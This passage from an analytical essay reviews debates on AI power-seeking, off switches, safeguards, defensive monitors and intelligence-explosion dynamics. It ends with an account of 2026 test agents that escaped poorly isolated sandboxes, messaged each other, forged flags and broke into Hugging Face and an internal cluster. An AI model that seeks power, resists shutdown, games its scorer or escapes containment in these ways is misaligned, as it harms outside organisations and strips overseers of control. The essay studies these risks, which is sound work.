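Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position roughly by how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over the possible goals. The action that gives more power by this measure is not always the one that more goals favor, and their appendix gives an example in which gaining power is a detour. The conclusion that the best policies seek power therefore depends on how the outcomes are connected and isn't true by definition.

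*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including imperfect ones, as long as changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the machine toward different outcomes. Even a machine that always picked the worst outcome would stay on in 18 of the 24 cases, because shutdown is the worst outcome in only six.

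This alone is weak evidence about the AI systems that companies train, mainly because developers don't choose goals at random. If a developer gives shutdown a reward of 5, the machine shuts down in all 24 cases. The No Free Lunch theorem has the same weakness, because it counts all possible problems equally. The count also depends on what is treated as a separate outcome. If shutting down with a saved log and shutting down without one are separate outcomes, staying on is best only three times in five.

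A trained system may not pursue its reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Turner himself later warned against treating a reward as a system's goal. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, so a robot rewarded for fetching coffee might just learn a habit of walking to the kitchen. Even if the robot does plan to stay switched on, that is a far more limited aim than taking over the world.

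The theorem does count against LeCun's suggestion that machines would be safe because nobody gave them a survival instinct. If a machine pursues outcomes, developers have to design or train it to allow itself to be shut down, which LeCun thinks they can easily do.

### Brakes and lists of exceptions

LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be "so stupid as to not include brakes". Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. But she called aligning machines with human values a research challenge.

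In Russell's example, a penalty can easily keep the robot from pressing the button. If pressing it reduces the robot's reward by 0.5, the robot expects a reward of 0.5 from pressing and 0.99 from not pressing, so it leaves the human alone. But it could instead lock the human in another room, which the penalty doesn't cover. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected that there are too many such exceptions to list. He added that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

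LeCun's best answer was that designers don't have to foresee everything, because they can change an objective when problems appear. His example was Facebook, his employer at the time, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that people could teach a machine good behavior much as they teach children.

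Russell thought this proved his case. LeCun had said that only very stupid people would give a very powerful machine the wrong objective, but Facebook had done so with a system that reached billions of people for hours every day.

Both had a point. Facebook chose a bad objective and later changed it, which is how LeCun expects engineering to work. But its software could not plan to prevent the change. A machine that understood its own situation might have a reason to, just as Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to protect its goal of playing chess. The Facebook example shows that people can correct a system that doesn't resist, which is easier than correcting one that does.

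Russell proposed that machines should be uncertain about what people want, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. Suppose a robot calculates a 70 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 4. If it leaves the switch working and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 7, because the owner prevents the loss. The robot therefore has a reason to let people switch it off.

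That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes. Bengio liked the approach in 2019 but thought it needed much more research. The approach at least addresses the problem of listing exceptions, since the robot has a reason to be cautious about things nobody mentioned.

### The cost module in LeCun's design

In his 2022 position paper, LeCun relied on the cost module, which scores how bad a state is, to keep a machine safe. Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of brain-like AI, collected everything specific that the paper says about the fixed part of this module in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and found only a few short passages. LeCun suggests there that the fixed part might make the machine curious and make it avoid "pain", such as damage,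 and "hunger", such as a low battery. It might also reward the machine for human company, praise and joy, and penalize it for human pain.

The design fits poorly with what LeCun said in 2019. He had argued that machines lack a survival instinct because they did not evolve, but a built-in penalty for a low battery is a simple survival instinct. He had also said that people must be able to update a machine's objective, but in the 2022 paper he wrote that the fixed part must be immune to learning and outside modification so that the machine doesn't drift toward bad behavior. This would also protect any mistake in the fixed part. Developers could still retrain the other part of the module or build a new machine, provided the existing machine didn't stop them.

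Byrnes argues that all three selfish drives give the machine reasons to escape human control. If people might not recharge it, the machine could flatter them into doing so, or put itself where it can recharge without permission. Removing the drives would not solve the problem, partly because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and partly because power and resources also help with useful goals such as designing a better solar cell.

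Byrnes is also skeptical that the friendly drives would work. The paper doesn't explain how to build them, so he guessed at a method. People could watch video from the robot and rate each frame for whether the humans in it seem happy, in pain or full of praise. Developers would train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the cost module. A machine could then get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. Or it might find that odd textures in a video of happy people raise the score, and make videos like that for itself to watch.

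A planner searches for plans with low costs, so it also searches for errors in the network that calculates those costs. Suppose the network wrongly assigns a low cost to one harmful plan in 100,000. A planner that evaluates a hundred harmful plans will probably not find any of these errors. One that evaluates 10 million will find about a hundred, and if one of those plans has a lower cost than every harmless plan, the planner will choose it. A better planner can therefore be more dangerous even with the same cost module.

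Byrnes admits he may have guessed wrong about what LeCun had in mind. LeCun's paper was also an early sketch, and most of its other parts were vague too. Byrnes replies that safety is different from the other missing details. If biologists proposed to create a new intelligent species, he writes, they should find out how to make it care about people before continuing. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might solve the problem, but considers the design worth studying even if nobody expects it to work.

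The JEPA experiments so far have not tested LeCun's proposal. The score that guided V-JEPA 2's robot arm measured only the distance to a goal picture, which was enough for moving cups but did not account for the welfare of people nearby. LeCun's claim to have a safer kind of AI therefore still depends on a part of the design that he has described but not yet demonstrated.

### Jetliners and second chances

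LeCun accepted in 2019 that developers would make mistakes, as they had with other technologies. "Early jetliners lost wings," he wrote, and early cars had no seat belts. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet, according to Park.

The history of jets partly supports him, because airlines began flying passengers in them without a complete theory of safe flight. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and two broke up in flight in 1954. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, tested another Comet in a water tank until its cabin split, and found metal fatigue. Manufacturers then built stronger aircraft.

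But this process depends on investigators being able to examine the wreckage and ground the other planes. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody able to do that. Their reply fails if smaller failures come first and teach developers enough to prevent the serious one. A capable AI might also behave better when it is being watched, so a long record of good behavior would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a jet.

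Bengio suggested during the debate that the participants disagreed partly about how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not be. If failure would kill everyone, a 0.1 percent chance of it would mean an expected loss of about 8 million lives. No airline would accept that level of risk, even if the estimate were ten times too high.

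The risk would be larger still if the 0.1 percent chance of failure applied to each powerful system separately. If developers built a thousand such systems and their failures were independent, the chance that all of them turned out well would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. LeCun uses the same formula to argue against language models. To reject it here, he would have to give the reply his critics give him, that errors are not independent and can be repaired. That reply is reasonable for failures that people survive and notice.

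He went further, writing that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell's counterexample was climate change. Nobody created corporations to endanger humanity, but fossil-fuel companies pursued profit, anticipated global warming decades in advance, and ran a campaign that in Russell's view outwitted everyone else. Even someone who doubts that climate change threatens human existence can accept it as an example of enormous harm that nobody designed.

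LeCun replied that society has been correcting badly aligned people and organizations for thousands of years, through education and law. He expects machines to be much easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly, which nobody can do with a chief executive's values. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and a company's power has limits that a superintelligence's might not have. LeCun admitted that society sometimes fails to control corporations and governments, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI.

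### Machines that police other machines

If the safeguards failed, LeCun would use a defensive AI to stop the harmful one. He thought a machine built only to do that would win every time if the two had similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". Bengio thought Russell was worried that defensive robots would have weapons and might also have the wrong goals. LeCun answered that the robots would be more like police than soldiers, and would have authority only over other AI systems.

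His claim about specialized machines is much too strong. General models have since done extremely well in specialized fields, as Claude did in mathematics. Protecting a society is also a much broader task than playing chess. A defender has to recognize attacks that might involve hacking, persuasion or fraud, so it may need to be almost as general as the attacker. The condition about computing power also might not hold, because a harmful system might get the most powerful computers first, or steal more.

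LeCun also suggested that powerful AI could help set the objectives of other AI. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio objected that if developers stop updating the discriminator, the first network finds a single kind of image that fools it and makes only that kind. To judge reliably, a defensive AI would have to keep improving as the AI it monitors improves.

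A weaker form of the idea is still good. A monitor can help by noticing suspicious behavior early and alerting a person, even if it couldn't defeat the system it watches, and several different monitors are harder to fool than one. But the people who run them have to make sure the monitors don't all miss the same things or start cooperating with the systems they watch.

### Bengio, Hinton and LeCun in 2026

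In 2019, Bengio thought it reasonable to believe that people would learn to handle misaligned goals, and he agreed with LeCun that the real issues were far from the Terminator scenarios in the media. He was more worried that a greedy person would use AI to gain power.

By September 2026, Bengio was telling the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he says that AI might eventually not need humans to do things in the physical world, and that one result, which he acknowledges is extreme, "could be the destruction of humanity". He adds that an AI that shut down a banking system would already be very serious. He wants treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons. On November 24, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reported that he worries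 society isn't ready for what is coming.

Bengio now has a more specific account of how a machine could come to act as if it wanted to survive. He argues that language models first learn to imitate people, who often write about survival and control. Trial-and-error training then makes the models better at achieving goals, and staying in operation is useful for most goals. He presents this as a hypothesis about what caused recent misbehavior by AI agents.

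The part about imitation is a strong reply to LeCun and Zador's article. Machines did not evolve, but language models learn from the writing of humans, who did. LeCun's argument about evolution applies better to a system that learns from videos of moving objects than to the models most companies now sell.

LeCun made another argument in 2019 that has since become weaker. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective". Until someone had at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. AI agents now choose their own steps on tasks that would take a person days. They may still lack lasting goals of their own, but some already devise unexpected ways to complete their tasks.

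Hinton makes the case for danger in similar terms. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview with *The Atlantic* in which he imagined an AI tasked with reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

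This second possibility seems to favor LeCun, but a machine could understand what people want without acting on it. Hinton said that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given, rather than human well-being. He expects that a much smarter AI would often take control "because that’s the way to get stuff done". He does not want to stop development. He compares good regulation to a steering wheel, not brakes, and wants independent evaluators to test models.

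LeCun has hardly changed his view. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he blames this year's break-ins by AI agents on bad oversight and badly designed containment. He called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded", and said that warnings of extinction from company leaders frighten the public and harm the industry. According to Park, he said in Seoul that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that progress will be gradual across many fields, so no all-powerful AI can suddenly appear.

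LeCun's insults add nothing to his case, and his remark about present systems doesn't address a warning about future ones. His claim that progress will be gradual matters more, because gradual progress would give engineers time to find and fix mistakes.

Bengio and LeCun also propose opposite solutions. LeCun wants to give machines objectives and build safeguards into them, whereas Bengio wants to build powerful systems that have no goals in the world. According to a text quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Bengio said at a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways. In the abstract of his 2026 conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he says that researchers observe more deception and self-preservation as AI gets better at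 reasoning and planning.

Bengio wants to use such a predictor, which he calls Scientist AI, first to check the actions of other systems. This is similar to LeCun's defensive AI, but Bengio's system would be designed to report what is true rather than to defeat an enemy. That avoids giving power to a second machine with its own goals. But people want AI to act as well as predict, and a company could turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would earn the most money and carrying it out.

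### Where the two sides part

LeCun accepts the first premise, and his article depends on it. He also accepts much of the second. He wrote to Russell that "designing good objectives is hard" and that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. He said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only if people who were smart enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to leave out the safeguards.

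LeCun disagrees with Russell and Byrnes about whether safeguards would work on a machine that plans better than the people who wrote them. LeCun treats a safeguard as a brake, which works the same however powerful the engine is. Russell and Byrnes think it is more like a tax law, because a smarter planner finds more ways around it. The tax law comparison seems better for a machine that searches for the plan that best meets its objective. LeCun may be right about a system that has learned good habits and searches less widely. Nobody yet knows which description will fit the most capable systems.

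They also disagree about the fourth premise, especially whether a machine could become too powerful to correct before people noticed that its goals were wrong. Near the end of the 2019 debate, LeCun wrote that they perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing such a machine with an objective nobody could change. In the last comment, Bengio answered that more powerful agents can exploit mistakes in their objectives more easily and do more damage by doing so, which leaves people less time to react.

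## Does crossing the threshold change everything?

The more suddenly dangerous machines arrive, the less time people would have to correct them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Other researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so quickly that a decade's progress takes months.

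### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow change

By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. They mean that people can study and govern AI as a tool, without treating it as a new species. They divide its progress into four stages, which Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, illustrates with these examples:

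1. **Invention.** Researchers develop a method, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. **Early adoption.** Individuals start using the products, for instance to make simple apps.
4. **Adaptation.** People and organizations rearrange what they do around the technology.

Speeding up the first stage of a process does little to speed up the last. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings around many small motors, which took decades.

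In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and the weapon affected world politics almost at once. They expect AGI's effects to come more slowly, because those effects will depend on products, laws and habits that do not exist when a company releases the model. People could therefore recognize AGI only in retrospect, and a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

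They apply the same argument to OpenAI's charter. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. No laboratory test of the model could answer that, because the charter's definition describes the state of the world as much as the machine.

One such threshold was the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that computers passed it and "not much about the world changed".

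Sales of AI have grown much faster than the comparison with electricity might suggest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. Over the first two years alone, revenue grew 15-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that buying a product is only early adoption, but their forecast of decades then depends on the fourth stage, where there is still little evidence about AI either way.

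*AI is not normal technology*, a response on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. Unlike electric motors, AI already helps develop its successors.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is a level of capability beyond which people would inevitably lose control of AI. They define *capability* as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and *power* as the ability to change the environment. A model might be capable of running a bank but unable to move money until someone connects it to the accounts. They expect companies to have good business reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

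The distinction is useful, but the two aren't completely separate. A system that is very good at hacking or persuasion may gain access nobody meant to give it, and, as Russell argued, it may have a reason to try.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that a monitor had blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or roughly 20,000, before they took effect. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. This oversight is ordinary institutional control of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but machines do nearly all of it, so it works only as well as the monitors do.

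Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in a September 2025 companion guide that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable. That November, they published a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects superintelligence soon. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until a strong form of AGI existed, that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. This narrows the dispute considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in their essay on milestones that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, and had called for early warning systems.

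### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

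Today's version needs less than Good's. A machine that was excellent only at AI research could start the process, even if it could not cook or run a company. A simple equation shows when the process would accelerate:

dA/dt = A^k

- **A** is the ability of AI, set at 1 at the start.
- **t** is time, in whatever unit fits the starting speed.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which ability grows.
- **k** is the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^k.

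| Time | k = 0 (no feedback) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | no limit |

Progress speeds up whenever k is above zero, but there is an explosion only if k is above 1, when each doubling takes less time than the one before. At k = 0.5, the first three doublings take 0.83, 1.17 and 1.66 units of time. At k = 1, they all take 0.69. At k = 1.5, they take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into two units. No machine can become infinitely capable, so something the equation leaves out has to stop the growth before then.

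Two opposing effects determine k. Better AI does more research, but the easy discoveries get used up. Suppose doubling A lets AI do four times as much research, while the next improvement takes twice as much work to find. Progress is then twice as fast, so k is 1. If the next improvement instead takes four times as much work, the effects cancel and k is 0. Good's argument establishes that there would be feedback, but not that k would be above 1.

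### Computing power, experiments and data

The equation treats ability as the only input, but AI research also needs computers to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Ten times as much labor and computing power makes progress ten times as fast. If only labor increases tenfold, progress is only about 3.5 times as fast, because the extra researchers, human or artificial, have to wait for computers to run their experiments. An intelligence explosion inside a company with a fixed number of chips would therefore need much stronger feedback than one in which the number of chips also grew.

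A bottleneck can also limit progress more than this formula implies. Thomas Kwa of METR, the nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can finish, considers the case where researchers can't substitute faster coding for their other work. If coding takes half their time, instant coding could at most double their output. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. A million AI researchers would still have to wait two months for the result of a two-month training run, though they might learn to predict it from smaller runs.

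Data could also be a limit. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that some abilities may require data from people or the physical world, which software can't collect at will. They also worry that researchers focus on popular ideas and miss the ones that would bring a breakthrough. Automation could make this worse if thousands of copies of one model all pursue the same ideas.

Three AI researchers raised related doubts in a discussion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zhang Yaqi describes in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement). Patel asked what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that models might still lack judgment in research. Beren Millidge thought they might excel at every benchmark but fail to apply that skill in the real world. Charlie O'Neill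 said that further progress might need a fundamentally new design that existing models can't invent. All three still found it plausible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years.

### How much AI research AI does

The leading laboratories now publish figures on this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale like the one for self-driving cars. On this scale, Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. The table also includes OpenAI figures reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

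| Company | Measure | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Work in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% in August |
| Anthropic | Work that Claude does with full autonomy | None in August |
| OpenAI | Days of work by AI agents per day of human work | 3.1 in mid-August |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 46% in November |
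| OpenAI | Checks on training runs that agents complete | 79% in November |
| OpenAI | Complex code for running trained models | 75% failure in November |

The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is remarkable, even if the exact number is doubtful. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude then investigated how much of each it does, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days is how long agents ran, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than a day of a person's.

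OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue. The "research intern" it announced in September can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, describes the agents' performance as uneven, and the last three rows of the table support this.

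None of these figures shows whether the models are improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

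The uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

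METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once the growth in computing power for experiments is counted, which would put the pace without AI above 1.5 times the old one. The two explanations overlap, because a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a reason to buy more computers to test them. But the difference matters for policy, because if experiments depend heavily on computing power, limiting it would be an effective way to slow an explosion.

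If equal gains on the index represent equal percentage gains in ability, then ability now doubles in half the time, and a k above 1 would produce such an acceleration. But extra computers and staff can also shorten doubling times without any feedback, so we can't infer k from one year of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return is yet visible. That is evidence against an imminent slowdown, though some bottlenecks would become visible only after AI had removed the present ones.

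### A threshold for speed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this acceleration that is more specific than AGI. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Anthropic wrote in its stock offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July 15, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

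This partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since even people with access to internal data disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and if it has, no catastrophe has followed. But it counts against their claim that thresholds are not worth acting on, at least for a threshold about the speed of research. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. A company that waited for full automation might start its precautions too late.

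Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommends replacing "AGI" in such discussions with the specific milestone that is supposed to change everything, such as fully automated AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), writing at the research organization RAND, propose a lower threshold in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They write that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. Claude's 26 percent is about half that level, if "leads" and "substantially automates" mean roughly the same thing.

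### How likely an explosion is

Patel changed his mind this autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where AI excels (Patel, 2026). A laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and it can often find out by measuring, without a deep theory. AI can try huge numbers of ideas and combine ones from distant fields. He thinks this kind of persistence might have produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before people did.

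The comparison works well for small experiments but less well for large ones, because checking a proof takes very little computation, while testing a recipe on a leading model can require an enormous number of chips. Somebody also has to decide what to measure, and models did badly at that in METR's tests.

On November 27, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They debated what Erdil called a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computers and a roughly fixed supply of data, for long enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. That would be 20 times the old pace. METR's estimate was twice the old pace.

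Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to make an intelligence explosion likely and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Patel summarized Erdil's view as about a 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. He expects companies to fully automate AI research soon, thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and believes the resulting acceleration would quickly remove weaknesses such as AI's need for so much training data.

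Erdil has become less skeptical. In an April 2025 episode, Patel introduced him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu as believing that AGI was three decades away. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are close enough that governments need a plan either way. That seems right, because a 20 percent chance of an event this large is too high to ignore, even if someone else puts it at 50.

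### LeCun's gradualism

LeCun rejects the whole scenario because he expects AI to progress gradually, field by field. He made this argument in Seoul against calls to slow AI down. Park reported that those calls followed warnings from Amodei and Altman.

LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will absorb even rapid advances slowly, while LeCun expects the advances themselves to be slow. His claim fits the record in robotics and O'Neill's suggestion that the next step needs a new design.

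But uneven progress doesn't rule out an explosion, because the feedback requires progress in only one field, AI research. AI that is bad at loading dishwashers could still improve AI if it is good enough at writing code and running experiments. LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and software, which are a large part of that work. To rule out an explosion, he would need to show that AI research also depends on abilities language models lack. The best candidate is judgment about which experiments to run, and OpenAI's and METR's results provide some support for this.

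### Which dangers need a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump in progress by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier pace. For example, chess programs made a little over five years of progress at once in 2007. AI Impacts finds that two widely discussed outcomes arguably require a large jump: one group gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a single moment of deployment on which everything depends.

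In the growth equation, the importance of a short lead depends on k. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, but one is 0.1 units of time behind. At t = 1.9, the leader is only 5 percent more capable if k = 0.5, but four times as capable if k = 1.5. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a lead of a few months matters little, because knowledge spreads quickly and countries take decades to put it to use. That is reasonable if k is below 1. If k is above 1 and growth is explosive, a short lead could be decisive, provided the rival couldn't steal the results.

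Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, says one of his main worries is the theft of AI systems. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If China stole such a system during the intelligence explosion, American laboratories might feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets.

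The fear that people would get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence also depends largely on a sudden jump in capability. But even if smaller failures came first, developers would have to recognize them and be willing to stop. Competition makes that harder whether progress is fast or slow.

Many other dangers don't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. A model that helps criminals break into hospital computer systems is already dangerous. A few companies could gain control over much of the economy through twenty years of steady growth. Governments and businesses could also hand over one decision after another because AI makes each a little better, until nobody left knows how to take them back. If change is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have more time both to notice this and to get used to it.

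Faster research makes some of these dangers worse even if the acceleration never becomes explosive. If research moves twice as fast, a safety team that needs a year to understand a new model falls behind by what used to be two years of progress. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI published its figures on accelerating research the same weekend.

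## The 2026 agent break-ins and what each side makes of them

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of outside organizations while the companies were testing the agents' hacking ability. LeCun blames the people who set up the tests. Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation for its own cases, but decided in September that its models had also behaved badly.

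Most of these tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove that it got in. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that normally has no connection to the internet. Developers usually turn off the safeguards that stop customers from using a model to hack, because they want to measure its full hacking ability.

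### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a difficult test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to work alone and get its flag by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 95 percent of the agents involved in the break-in used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

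Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

The sandboxes were also poorly isolated, because they could all reach a shared service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. During training in May, agents had already learned to leave each other messages on the service and get online through it. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how important it was. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Agents were exchanging messages again within about a day.

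About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Submitting the flag would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they got it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check this. To learn more about the scorer, about 700 agents joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

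Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its internal network on July 19. By then, agents had turned back to that network, and they gained administrator access to a research cluster the same day. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

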